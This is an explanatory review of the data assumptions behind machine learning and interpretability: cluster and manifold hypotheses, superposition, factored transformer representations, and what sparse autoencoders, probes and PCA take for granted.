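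Now give each labelled example a score: 1 if it lies in the cluster and has the label that is more likely there, −1 if it lies in the cluster and has the other label, and 0 if it lies elsewhere. The expected score is $\delta_j$. The vote can go wrong only if the average of the $n$ scores is zero or less, which means it has missed its expected value by at least $\delta_j$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray, the probability of this is at most $2e^{-n\delta_j^2/2}$. A wrong vote adds $\delta_j$ to the error rate, so the expected error above that of the best possible classifier is at most

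$$2\sum_j \delta_j e^{-n\delta_j^2/2}.$$

If the data form two equal clusters, each containing one class, this bound is about 1.3% with 40 labels and below 0.01% with 80. Without the cluster assumption, the error typically falls at a rate between $n^{-1/2}$ and $n^{-1}$, so doubling the number of labels at best halves it.

The bound covers only errors inside the clusters; outside them, Rigollet shows that unlabelled data do not improve the rate. To get a single exponential rate, he also requires every nonzero $\delta_j$ to exceed a fixed minimum, which shrinks as the number of clusters grows. With 100 equal clusters, each containing a single class, the bound reaches 1.3% only at 100,000 labels. This is pessimistic, since the vote in such a cluster can be wrong only if the cluster has no labelled examples, and 500 labels are enough to bring the expected error below 1%. But the number of labels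 needed still grows with the number of clusters.

In practice the learner also has to find the clusters, using $m$ unlabelled examples. Rigollet assumes that clusters have no infinitely thin parts and lie at least some minimum distance apart. Finding the clusters then adds a term to the error that shrinks roughly as $m^{-\alpha}$ for some constant $\alpha$. Mey and Loog point out that the number of unlabelled examples must therefore grow exponentially with the number of labelled ones to keep the exponential rate.

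Even this is optimistic in high dimensions. For a density with two derivatives that crosses the threshold at a steady slope, one of Rigollet's estimators gives $\alpha = 2/(4+d)$, where $d$ is the ambient dimension. Each small photograph in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values, so halving the extra term would take $2^{1538}$ times as many unlabelled photographs. The cluster assumption evidently does not remove the curse of dimensionality by itself, and must be combined with something like the manifold assumption. The theorem does not directly cover the two assumptions together, because data lying exactly on a surface have no ordinary density and their clusters are infinitely thin. However, Rigollet says that the theory extends to other definitions of a cluster, as long as a learner can estimate the clusters reliably.

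### When unlabelled data cannot help

Unlabelled examples show where the data lie, which helps predict labels only if the labels are linked to the data's distribution. Mey and Loog's survey collects results for cases without such a link. In the simplest, due to Seeger, one set of parameters generates the inputs and an independent set determines their labels, so no number of unlabelled examples changes what a Bayesian learner believes about the labels. Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) reached a similar conclusion from causal reasoning. If the inputs are causes of an illness, knowing how common they are doesn't help a learner work out how they produce it. Symptoms, however, can contain information about the illness in their pattern, because the illness helps produce that pattern.

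The manifold assumption does not supply this link. Lafferty and Wasserman (2007) studied regression, in which the learner predicts a number instead of a class. They showed that a learner with only labelled examples can adapt to the dimension of an unknown surface, and that its error falls at the same best guaranteed rate as that of a learner who works directly on the surface. Low dimension makes the problem easier for both learners. Knowing the surface improves the rate only with a further assumption, such as that nearby points in the same dense region have similar outputs.

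An example from Niyogi (2013) seems to contradict this. The data lie on a closed loop that can bend in any way in the plane, and each class occupies one half of the loop. A learner who knows the loop only has to find the two points where the class changes. Without that knowledge the task is impossible, because for any finite set of labelled points there is a loop that passes through all the points of one class before reaching the other. Mey and Loog attribute the difference to Lafferty and Wasserman considering only smooth functions, which are easy enough to learn without knowing the surface. If Niyogi's loops also had to be smooth, labelled examples would be enough in his case too.

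Singh and colleagues (2008) found that unlabelled data improve the rate of learning only when the gaps between groups are too narrow to detect from the labelled examples but wide enough to detect from the unlabelled ones. When the cluster assumption is false, unlabelled data can make a classifier worse, as in the example with the class change at 3. Pavlidis and colleagues note that the assumption is hard to verify with few labels, which is also when there is most reason to rely on it.

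### Why classes might match the gaps

Bengio and colleagues suggest that classes would match gaps in the data because people named groups that were already separate. In their account, human brains discovered these groups and cultures passed on the names. Machine-learning tasks often consist of predicting those names.

This is a plausible account of words like "cup" and "car". It works less well for categories defined by convention, such as "adult", which begins at a particular birthday. It also assumes that the gaps exist, so it can explain why classes match them but is not evidence for them.

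People also name things at several levels, such as "dog" and "basenji", so one class can contain several separate groups. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) proposes that standard image collections have many more clusters than classes. If so, Rigollet's method needs labels in many more clusters than there are classes.

### One generator or one for each class

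In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) looked for gaps between the classes in real image collections. They hypothesized that images lie on a union of manifolds of different dimensions. (Mathematically, separate surfaces of the same dimension would still count as one manifold.) In MNIST, one could probably deform any 2 into any other 2 through a series of legible digits, but not a 2 into an 8. 8s also seem to vary in more ways than 1s.

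Their test relies on a limitation of image generators. Many generators draw a list of random numbers $z$ from a source, usually a normal distribution, and turn it into an image $G(z)$ with a neural network. The function $G$ is continuous, and the source is connected, meaning it is all in one piece. Brown and colleagues prove that the generated images must also form a connected set.

To see why, suppose the images fell into two separate pieces, so that every $z$ led to one or the other. A small enough change in $z$ could not carry the image across the gap, so the values of $z$ leading to one piece would be cut off from those leading to the other. That is impossible if the source is in one piece. The formal proof also has to include limit points, which are images the generator can approach but never produce, but adding them to a connected set leaves it connected.

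A single generator therefore has to produce some images in any gap between the classes, while a separate generator for each class does not. Brown and colleagues reasoned that if the separate generators do better, the simplest explanation is that the data are disconnected. They used Wasserstein autoencoders that turned 20 random numbers into an image. The separate generators had the same design as the single one and used the same total computation, but together they had more parameters. To check whether the extra parameters mattered, the researchers also trained separate generators on random groups of images. In another version, a clustering algorithm divided each collection into ten groups without using the labels.

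The table gives the average FID over three runs. FID measures how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

| Collection | Single generator | One per random group | One per class | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.1 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 51.2 | 61.1 | 36.8 | 35.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.8 | 77.6 | 83.7 | 97.6 |
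| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 146.7 | 154.7 | 133.3 | 139.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 145.0 | 146.5 | 209.9 | 134.3 |

On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, dividing the images by class improved the scores and dividing them at random worsened them, so the extra parameters do not explain the improvement. The SVHN results are inconclusive because the random groups did best of the first three setups, and the scores for the single generator and the class generators had standard errors of 12 and 15.

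On CIFAR-100, the class generators did much worse than the single generator. Brown and colleagues suggest that 500 images per class are too few to train a generator. The good score with ten larger clusters fits this explanation, but the random groups fit it less well. If there were a hundred of them, as the description of the experiment implies, they were as small as the classes, yet they scored well, at 146.5. Brown and colleagues also say that a single generator given the class label as an extra input beats the ordinary one on CIFAR-100, but in their results it did worse, 206.0 against 145.0.

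Results with other generators are more favourable to dividing by class. With variational autoencoders, it helped on every dataset except CIFAR-100, where it was slightly worse (203.3 against 198.4), while random groups were worse than a single generator on all five. With a two-stage generator, dividing by class helped even on CIFAR-100 (189.5 against 204.0). The benefit of dividing by class is therefore fairly robust.

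### Whether a better fit shows separate pieces

The benefit is weaker evidence that the data are disconnected. The proof shows that a single generator must give the gap some probability, but this can be tiny. For example, $G(z) = \tanh(1000z)$ is continuous, but if $z$ comes from a standard normal distribution, the output lands between −0.9 and 0.9 only about once in 850 samples. A single generator can therefore imitate disconnected data very closely if it learns a steep enough function. How much worse it does in practice depends on how hard such functions are to learn, which the proof does not cover.

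A class is also easier to model than a whole collection, whether or not there are gaps between classes. For example, photographs of a cup on a turntable form a connected loop. Ten generators, each trained on a tenth of the loop, might well beat one trained on the whole loop, because each has less to learn. The comparison with random groups does not rule this out, since each random group is about as varied as the full collection. A better control would be to divide a collection known to be connected into neighbouring pieces and see whether the score improves just as much.

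Two of Brown and colleagues' other comparisons suggest that gaps between classes do not fully explain the advantage of separate class generators. In the first, they gave a single variational autoencoder a source with ten peaks, which makes it easier to put little probability in the gaps. On MNIST this barely helped: it scored 108.7, against 110.7 for the ordinary source and 81.5 for separate class generators (lower is better). This is not a strong test, because the peaks started only three standard deviations apart. In the second, a clustering algorithm chose the groups, and separate variational autoencoders did worse than a single one on every collection except MNIST. So even if the classes are separate pieces, this algorithm did not reliably find them without labels, which a semi-supervised learner would have to do.

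The claim that classes are strictly disconnected is also fragile, because a continuous series of ambiguous digits would be enough to join the 1s to the 7s. Brown and colleagues accept that these two classes may be connected. This hardly matters for learning, since the cluster assumption only requires data to be sparse between classes. Brown and colleagues' results make such sparse regions plausible for many image classes, though some of the sparseness may come from how people assembled the datasets. CIFAR-10, for instance, includes cars and large trucks but excludes pickup trucks. The experiments cover only images, so claims about clusters in a network's activations, or in two-dimensional plots of them, need separate evidence.

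### Different dimensions for different classes

The other half of the hypothesis is that the pieces differ in dimension. Brown and colleagues estimated the dimension of each class separately, using the same neighbour-distance estimator as Pope and colleagues, and found a wide range of estimates in every collection except SVHN. They then repeated the estimates on random subsets of each class, usually of 1,000 images. The estimates varied much less within a class than between classes, so sampling error does not explain the range.

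The differences had modest practical value. On CIFAR-100, classes with higher estimated dimension were somewhat harder to classify, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.27. Giving those classes more weight in training raised accuracy from 61.38% to 61.77%. Matching the number of random inputs in each class's generator to the class's estimated dimension did not significantly improve results on real images, but it helped on artificial datasets whose two classes had very different dimensions.

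In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) accept these results as evidence for a union of manifolds, but they also give a reason to be cautious about the estimates. In the image classifier ResNet-34, the estimates for individual ImageNet classes increase from layer to layer, although such a network cannot increase the true dimension. Something other than dimension must be affecting these estimates, and it could also affect comparisons between classes.

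Wang and Wang (2024), in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that dimension varies from point to point even within a connected piece. They propose that images lie on a CW complex, a shape made by gluing together parts of different dimensions, like a sheet of paper with a thread attached. Brown and colleagues had acknowledged that their hypothesis does not cover this case. Wang and Wang regard details such as human hands as higher-dimensional than the rest of the picture, and they wanted partly to explain why diffusion models had trouble with such details.

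## The case that data are built from shared factors

The main argument for the shared-factor assumption is that it can reduce how much a learner has to learn. Under the cluster assumption, one label can apply to a whole group, but it doesn't help with other groups. The turntable collection, for example, has 20 objects in 90 positions under 5 lights, which makes 9,000 combinations. A learner that treats every combination as a separate case has 9,000 cases to learn, while one that describes a photograph by its object, position and light has only 20 + 90 + 5 = 115 values to learn.

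### Sharing weights between tasks

Suppose a learner has 100 tasks, and the answer to each is a weighted sum of the same 1,000 inputs. Learning the tasks separately means finding 1,000 weights for each, or 100,000 in all. If the inputs affect all 100 answers only through 10 factors, each a weighted sum of the inputs, the learner needs 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 weights to compute the factors and 100 × 10 = 1,000 to combine them into answers, for a total of 11,000.

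With $t$ tasks, the two totals are $1{,}000t$ and $10{,}000 + 10t$ weights, so sharing starts to save weights at 11 tasks. The saving is largest for a task that arrives after the learner has found the factors. Without noise, a learner needs about as many examples as there are unknown weights, so a 101st task then takes about 10 examples instead of 1,000. Examples from every task help to determine the same 10,000 weights, which is what Bengio and colleagues mean by sharing "statistical strength". In their version, each task depends on only some of the factors, and the learner gains because these subsets overlap. One of their examples is SENNA, a language-processing system that used the same representations for six tasks, including labelling parts of speech and parsing sentences. It beat or came close to the best results on these tasks, and was simpler and much faster than earlier systems.

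If the 100 tasks have unrelated weights, no 10 factors can reproduce them all, and forcing the tasks to share factors will make the predictions worse. Even when sharing works, the learner could replace the 10 original factors with 10 different mixtures of them and get the same predictions by adjusting the last 1,000 weights. Whether data can identify the true factors is therefore a separate question.

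### Codes that combine

A clustering code has one unit for each cluster and turns on a single unit for each input, so 20 units distinguish 20 cases. In a distributed code, several units can be on at once, each marking a different property, so 20 units can form $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) patterns. Bengio and colleagues write that, with a number of parameters proportional to $N$, clustering distinguishes about $N$ regions of the input space, while a distributed code can distinguish up to about $2^N$, or $2^k$ if only $k$ units are on at a time.

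The number of cases that the units can distinguish depends on the dimension of the input. In a simple network, each unit divides the input space with a flat boundary, and a case is a region on a particular side of every boundary. Twenty units divide a two-dimensional input into at most 211 regions, and they can produce all 1,048,576 cases only if the input has at least 20 dimensions.

Bengio and colleagues attribute the gain to reusing parameters across examples. Examples from all over the space help to set the parameters of each unit in a distributed code, so a unit for "lit from the left" can learn from both cups and cars. In a clustering code, a cluster's parameters depend only on nearby examples.

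A learner that can tell the million patterns apart must still learn the right answer for each. If the answers were unrelated, it would need a million examples whatever code it used. But if the answer is a weighted sum of the 20 units plus a constant, it only has to learn 21 numbers. The exponential saving therefore depends on the factors having simple combined effects on the answer, which is a stronger assumption than that the factors exist.

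### Activations as sums of directions

Interpretability researchers apply the same idea to activations. They usually call the factors features, and a feature might be whether a text is a question or how positive its tone is. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the linear representation hypothesis as

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(x)\,a_i.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation for the text $x$, $z_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in that text, and $a_i$ is the feature's direction. The features are shared in the sense that their directions stay the same across texts while their strengths vary. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) uses a version of this formula to explain why different models often have similar representations.

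"Linear" describes only the step from features to activation. The features themselves are almost always complicated functions of the text. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) distinguish linearity from decomposability, which means that an activation breaks down into features one can understand separately. They expect linearity because networks consist mostly of weighted sums, so a later layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

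A layer that encodes features linearly can store at most as many freely varying features as it has dimensions. If three such features share a two-dimensional activation, some change in their strengths leaves the activation unchanged, so no decoder can detect it.

The sparsity assumption, that only a few features are active in any one text, removes this limit. The simplest case has two features and one dimension, with activation $h = z_1 - z_2$, where the feature strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$ are never negative. If only one feature is active, the sign of $h$ shows which one and its size shows how strongly. A ReLU, a standard network component that replaces negative numbers with zero, then gives $z_1$ when applied to $h$ and $z_2$ when applied to $-h$. This decoding fails only when both features are active, which happens in one text in 400 if each is independently active in 5% of texts.

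Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that how well the features can be recovered in this example depends heavily on the decoder. As the features become sparser, the ReLU decoder recovers a share of each feature's variance that approaches 100%, whereas no linear decoder can recover more than half. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions.

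Elhage and colleagues showed that training can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, an active feature adds 31% of its value to the readings of its two neighbours and subtracts 81% of its value from the readings of the other two. The network subtracts a small constant from each reading, which reduces the positive errors, and then applies a ReLU, which removes the negative ones by setting negative values to zero. Without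 the ReLU, the same network stored only the two most important features, however often the features were absent.

Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how much of this applies to real networks. They set out to explain polysemantic neurons, single units that respond to several unrelated features. Such neurons are common in language models, but they are weak evidence for superposition because, as Shi and colleagues note, perpendicular feature directions also produce them if the directions do not line up with the neurons.

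### How many features fit

Suppose that at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1, and that every direction has length one. Taking the dot product of the activation with $a_i$ gives

$$z_i + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(a_i\cdot a_j).$$

The sum is interference from the other active features. If every overlap $a_i\cdot a_j$ is smaller than $\varepsilon/k$ in size, the total interference is smaller than $\varepsilon$. In high dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, and the argument of Garg and colleagues shows that about

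$$d = \frac{4k^2\ln m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

dimensions are enough to keep every overlap that small. For a million features, ten active at a time, and errors below 0.5 (enough to tell "on" from "off"), this comes to about 22,000 dimensions. Each doubling of the number of features adds only about 1,100 more. The guarantee is cautious, since it allows for all the interference pushing the same way, when in practice much of it would cancel.

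The required width depends much more strongly on the number of active features, $k$. Garg and colleagues prove that any linear readout needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$, so doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples the width. A nonlinear decoder that finds the feature strengths with the smallest total that would produce the activation needs only on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions, where $m$ is the total number of features. They conclude that the hypothesis that features are stored linearly is different from the hypothesis that they can be read linearly, although researchers have often treated the two as equivalent.

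These results also change the meaning of "a modest number of factors" from few overall to few per text. A model could have millions of features, far more than its dimensions, as long as each text uses only a few. The description of each text then stays short, just as a sentence can be short even when it draws on a large vocabulary.

### What independence adds

Much of the early theory of superposition assumed that features are independent, though the formula does not require it. If features are independent, the presence of one gives no information about another, so interference between them is pure noise and the best arrangement keeps their overlaps small or negative.

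In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the arrangement of feature directions depended on how the features were correlated. Features that always appeared together took perpendicular directions when there was room, neighbouring directions when there was less, and merged into a single direction when there was less still. Features that never appeared together took opposite directions, where the ReLU could remove the interference.

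Prieto and colleagues found that interference can help when the correlations come from real text. In the networks they trained to record 10,000 common words, related words such as the names of sports formed clusters with only 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but returned when they penalised large weights. Storing every word at full strength and filtering out the interference requires a total squared weight of about 10,000, one for each word. Projecting the words onto the 200 patterns in which they most often occur together requires only 200, and related words then reinforce each other. Ordinary language model training also penalises large weights, so independence is probably the least realistic of the three properties.

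### Five hidden processes

None of these toy networks had to discover the features, because the researchers supplied them as separate inputs. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) hid the features inside single tokens. They ran five random processes side by side, each with a hidden state and each emitting one symbol per step. Three of the processes had three possible symbols and two had four, giving $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ combinations. Each combination became one token, and an extra token marked the start of a sequence. In the paper's numbering, token 347 stands for the symbols 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3. The network received only an arbitrary label for each token, with no sign that the token combined five symbols.

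To predict the next token as well as possible, a network has to track what the past tokens imply about the hidden states. For a process with three hidden states, it has to track three probabilities, one for each state. They add up to one, so two of them determine the third. The other two processes have a more unusual mathematical form, but each of their states also takes two numbers to describe.

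A joint code would store a value for every combination of states. There are $3^5 = 243$ of these and their sum is fixed, so the code varies in 242 dimensions. A factored code would store the two numbers for each process separately, in perpendicular sets of directions, and needs only $5 \times 2 = 10$. If the processes are independent, the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities:

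$$P(s_1,\dots,s_5 \mid \text{past}) = \prod_{n=1}^{5} P(s_n \mid \text{past}).$$

The ten numbers then determine all 242, and the factored code loses nothing.

Both codes have an intrinsic dimension of ten. In the joint code, the activations would lie on a ten-dimensional surface that curves through 242 dimensions, while in the factored code they would lie in a flat ten-dimensional subspace. PCA can distinguish the two because it measures linear dimension. Capturing 95% of the variance would take 135 components for the joint code and ten for the factored one.

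Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token. The main ones had four layers and 120-dimensional activations. Capturing 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 principal components before training and 11 after. A width of 120 is too small for the full joint code, but networks with a width of 480 also learned the factored code.

A linear readout could recover the state of knowledge about each process. To locate this information in the network's activations, the researchers varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed, and measured how many dimensions the activations used. The counts for the five processes added up to 14 dimensions, while the combined data used 12. The two totals would be equal if the five sets of directions were exactly perpendicular, so the separation was good but not perfect. The separation began in the network's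 first step, the table that turns each token into a vector. That table had about 12 important directions, the number needed to record the five symbols separately.

The form of the output probably favors a network that stores the processes separately. A language model computes the logarithm of each token's probability, up to a shared constant, as a weighted sum of the entries of its final activation. When the processes are independent, that logarithm is a sum of five terms, one for each symbol, and such a network can add them directly.

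A factored code can be exact even when the processes affect one another, as long as their hidden states are conditionally independent given the past tokens. In another experiment, the processes formed a chain, with the symbols of earlier processes affecting how later ones behaved. The tokens still revealed every symbol, so once the past tokens were known, one hidden state gave no further information about another. The trained networks again used about ten dimensions.

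### When a factored code loses information

A factored code is inaccurate when the observations themselves link the factors. Suppose two switches are each equally likely to be on or off, and a message reports both positions. Half the time, a random message replaces the true one. If the message is "both on", the correct probabilities are as follows.

| Positions | Correct probability | Implied by a factored code |
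|---|---|---|
| Both on | 62.5% | 56.25% |
| Only the first on | 12.5% | 18.75% |
| Only the second on | 12.5% | 18.75% |
| Both off | 12.5% | 6.25% |

The factored code records only that each switch has a 75% chance of being on, and multiplies these probabilities. It loses the link between the switches, which are related because the message was either genuine and right about both or random and uninformative about both. If the first switch turns out to be off, the message must have been random, so the probability that the second is on should drop to 50%, but the factored code leaves it at 75%.

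Shai and colleagues created the same problem by replacing between 0.1% and 50% of the tokens in their sequences with random ones. At every rate, the networks first compressed their activations to about ten dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, the activations stayed close to the factored code. At higher rates, the networks slowly used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information, though even at 50% their activations resembled the factored code more than the joint one.

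The researchers conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards factoring, even when this makes them somewhat less accurate. The early phase of training fits this, but it would also occur if the separate states carried most of the useful information and training picked up the most useful information first. The wide networks trained without noise are stronger evidence, because they had room for either code and both would have predicted equally well. The bias also appears in other architectures, though it may be weaker there. A recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, needed ten components at a width of 32 and about 16 at a width of 64.

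### From synthetic sequences to natural text

Shai and colleagues call it "plausible" that larger models also factor what they learn, because they argue that the pressure to do so grows with the number of factors. For 20 three-state factors, a joint code would need about 3.5 billion dimensions, while a factored code would need 40. No existing model has activations nearly that wide, so models can't use a full joint code for text. But a model could also combine the two, for example by storing closely linked factors together and the rest separately.

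The synthetic sequences were also unusually favourable to factoring. Every token contained a symbol from every process, and the same five processes ran throughout. A word in a novel gives information about only a few factors, and the relevant factors change from page to page. Many factors also stay linked after one has read the text. For instance, if an email could be either a joke or a threat, the writer's mood and intentions remain linked until the reader learns which it is. How much a factored code would lose on such text is unknown.

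These experiments also do not support the sparse part of the linear representation hypothesis. Each of the five factors has a value at every step and occupies two dimensions rather than one. Together they use only ten of the 120 dimensions, so superposition was unnecessary.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give more direct evidence for sparse features in natural text. They reasoned that if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, a small sparse autoencoder should find the most common features, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 dictionary vectors on the outputs of two large models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features found with roughly 4,000 vectors had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. Autoencoders trained on different collections of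 text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, whereas PCA components mostly had no matches, and never more than 15% did.

These matches are expected if the models reuse a shared set of directions, and hard to explain if the features depend mainly on which texts the researchers chose. But the same method produced all the matched dictionaries, so some of the agreement could come from the method.

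## What each interpretability method takes for granted

An SAE describes any input as a sum of dictionary vectors, even random numbers. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point to cases in which SAEs, probes and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. They compare these cases to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They propose treating each interpretability method as a statistical estimator, which means stating the model whose quantities it is supposed to estimate.

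Interpretability methods depend on these assumptions to different degrees. A few computations are undefined until the user supplies an assumption. More often, a method runs on any activations, but its output estimates something that exists only if the assumption is true. For example, a clustering algorithm estimates the centres of groups, and if there are no groups, it returns the centres of arbitrary pieces of the data. In other cases, the output is a fact about the activations, such as how much they vary in some direction, and only the conclusion people usually draw from it depends on the assumption.

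### Probes, averages and principal components

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and stores two features along the directions $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, so that

$$x = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2.$$

The directions $a_1$ and $a_2$ are not perpendicular, since their dot product is 0.6. A linear probe for the first feature needs a vector $w$ such that $w\cdot x = z_1$ for all values of the two strengths. This requires $w\cdot a_1 = 1$ and $w\cdot a_2 = 0$, and the only solution is $w = (1, -0.75)$, which points 37 degrees away from $a_1$. So $w$ measures the first feature correctly, but adding that feature to an activation requires $a_1$ instead. The vectors $w$ and $a_1$ point the same way only if $a_1$ and $a_2$ are perpendicular.

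When the property is a class, such as whether a text is a question, the probe draws a flat boundary and predicts "yes" on one side. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves when a single SAE unit can separate a concept with such a boundary, and the same geometry applies to probes. The convex hull of a set is the smallest shape with no dents or holes that contains it. A flat boundary can separate the concept's activations from all the others only if the convex hulls of the two sets do not meet. If a network stored temperature along a straight line, a probe could pick out "hot" or "cold" but not "mild", which lies between them. If the line bent into an arc, a flat boundary could pick out "mild" as well. A probe can therefore succeed when the network doesn't store the concept along a straight line, and fail when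 the information is present.

A simpler way to get a direction is to average the activations of texts with some property and subtract the average for texts without it. If activations are sums of directions, this difference of means is

$$\bar x_{\text{with}} - \bar x_{\text{without}} = \sum_i \left(\bar z_{i,\text{with}} - \bar z_{i,\text{without}}\right)a_i.$$

If the two groups differ only in the first feature, the result points exactly along $a_1$, even though the directions overlap. But suppose the first feature is stronger by 1 in the first group and the second feature is also stronger by 0.5, perhaps because the positive film reviews in the collection are longer. The difference is then $a_1 + 0.5a_2 = (1.3, 0.4)$, which mixes sentiment with length. The method assumes that the groups match in everything except the property of interest.

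PCA uses no labels, and each of its components has to be perpendicular to the ones before it. If the two features in the example are uncorrelated and equally variable, the first component points along $a_1 + a_2$ and accounts for 80% of the variance, and the second points along $a_1 - a_2$, so neither matches a feature. The components match the features only if the features are uncorrelated, have perpendicular directions and differ in variance. (If uncorrelated, perpendicular features vary equally, every direction in their plane has the same variance, so PCA can't single out the features' directions.) The variance PCA computes for each component is correct even when the components don't match the features.

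### The model that a sparse autoencoder inverts

To see what an SAE assumes, write the linear representation hypothesis in matrix form and add noise:

$$x = Dz + \text{noise}.$$

The columns of $D$ are the features' directions, each of length one, and $z$ lists their strengths, which are never negative. Suppose also that the noise is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, and that each strength independently follows an exponential distribution with mean $\tau$, which makes small values the most likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a list of strengths, given the activation, is proportional to

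$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-Dz\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i z_i\right).$$

The most probable strengths are those that minimise the negative logarithm of this expression. Multiplying that by $2\sigma^2$, which doesn't move the minimum, gives

$$\lVert x-Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i, \qquad \lambda = \frac{2\sigma^2}{\tau}.$$

This is the standard SAE objective. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalises using many directions or using them strongly. Training minimises the sum of this objective over a large collection of activations by adjusting both the directions and the strengths. Without the limit on the directions' length, training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Bhalla and colleagues describe SAEs as the inverse of the hypothesis because SAEs work back from activations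 to features.

Sparsity lets an SAE succeed where PCA fails. If usually only one of the two features in the earlier example is active at a time, the activations gather along two rays, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a dictionary containing those two directions reconstructs them with the lowest loss. PCA would still return the mixtures. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) points out that proofs that methods like the SAE recover the true directions typically assume independent, sparse strengths and little overlap between directions. If activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions, the SAE still returns the dictionary it found best for compressing them, but a vector in that dictionary need not represent anything the network stores separately. For example, several vectors may each cover part of one curved concept.

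As Zhang and colleagues point out, researchers name a vector based on the examples that activate it most strongly. This also assumes that those examples are typical of the rest.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata traces the popularity of SAEs to a belief in superposition. If a network's neurons already match understandable concepts, there is little need to train a second network to separate those concepts. The SAE objective does not require superposition, since a dictionary can consist of perpendicular vectors, but superposition is an assumption behind the decision to use an SAE.

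### How the encoder limits the shape of a concept

Searching for the best strengths for every new activation would be slow, so an SAE computes them in a single step:

$$z = g(W^{\top}x + b).$$

SAE designs differ mainly in the function $g$. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that this choice restricts the concepts an SAE can find. A unit can stand for one concept only if the region of activations that turns it on matches the region that the concept occupies, and $g$ limits the shapes that the unit's region can have.

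The original sparse autoencoder design uses a ReLU, so a unit is on whenever its weighted sum is above zero, which puts the activation on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU, a later design, moves the boundary by requiring the sum to exceed a learned threshold, but keeps it flat. Both designs therefore assume, as a linear probe does, that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. This assumes more than that concepts are directions. Two concepts can lie along the same direction at different strengths, and no flat boundary can then separate the weaker one from everything else, because it lies between the stronger one and the activations that contain neither.

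TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero, so whether a unit is active depends on the other units' values. Leaving aside the constants $b$, doubling an activation doubles every value and doesn't change which $k$ are largest. TopK therefore separates concepts by angle, regardless of length. It also uses the same number of vectors for every activation, which suits concepts that all have the same dimension.

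Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data. The first dataset had round clusters in two dimensions, including one that no straight line could separate from the others. They scored units by F1, which is 1 when a unit turns on for every example of a concept and for nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 for the cluster that a line could separate, but never exceeded 0.5 for the one that no line could separate. The second dataset had clusters of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variance within a cluster only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension, while the other designs used more vectors for clusters with more dimensions.

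Hindupur and colleagues also designed SpaDE, which measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned reference points. It gives the nearest points strengths that add up to one and the rest a strength of zero, and the number of nonzero strengths can vary. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster. They chose the data to break the other designs' assumptions, so these results show what happens when an assumption fails but not how often it does. SpaDE itself assumes that ordinary distance separates concepts, and they warn that it can split one concept into many special cases.

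The encoder also affects the angles between dictionary vectors. Suppose an SAE uses the same vectors of length one to compute strengths and to rebuild activations, with no added constants. If two vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$ rebuild an activation exactly, then

$$z_1 = d_1\cdot x = d_1\cdot(z_1d_1 + z_2d_2) = z_1 + z_2\,(d_1\cdot d_2).$$

Since $z_2$ isn't zero, the vectors must be perpendicular. Costa and Tolooshams show that training pushes this design towards perpendicular vectors for features that are active together, while less constrained designs can keep some overlap. The angles between dictionary vectors therefore depend partly on the SAE's design.

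### Clusters and two-dimensional maps

The most common clustering algorithm, k-means, places a chosen number of centres to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. It always returns that number of groups, even when the data has no separate clusters. With two centres and points spread evenly from 0 to 6, for example, it splits the points at 3. Because it uses only distance to a centre, it works best when the groups are round and similar in size.

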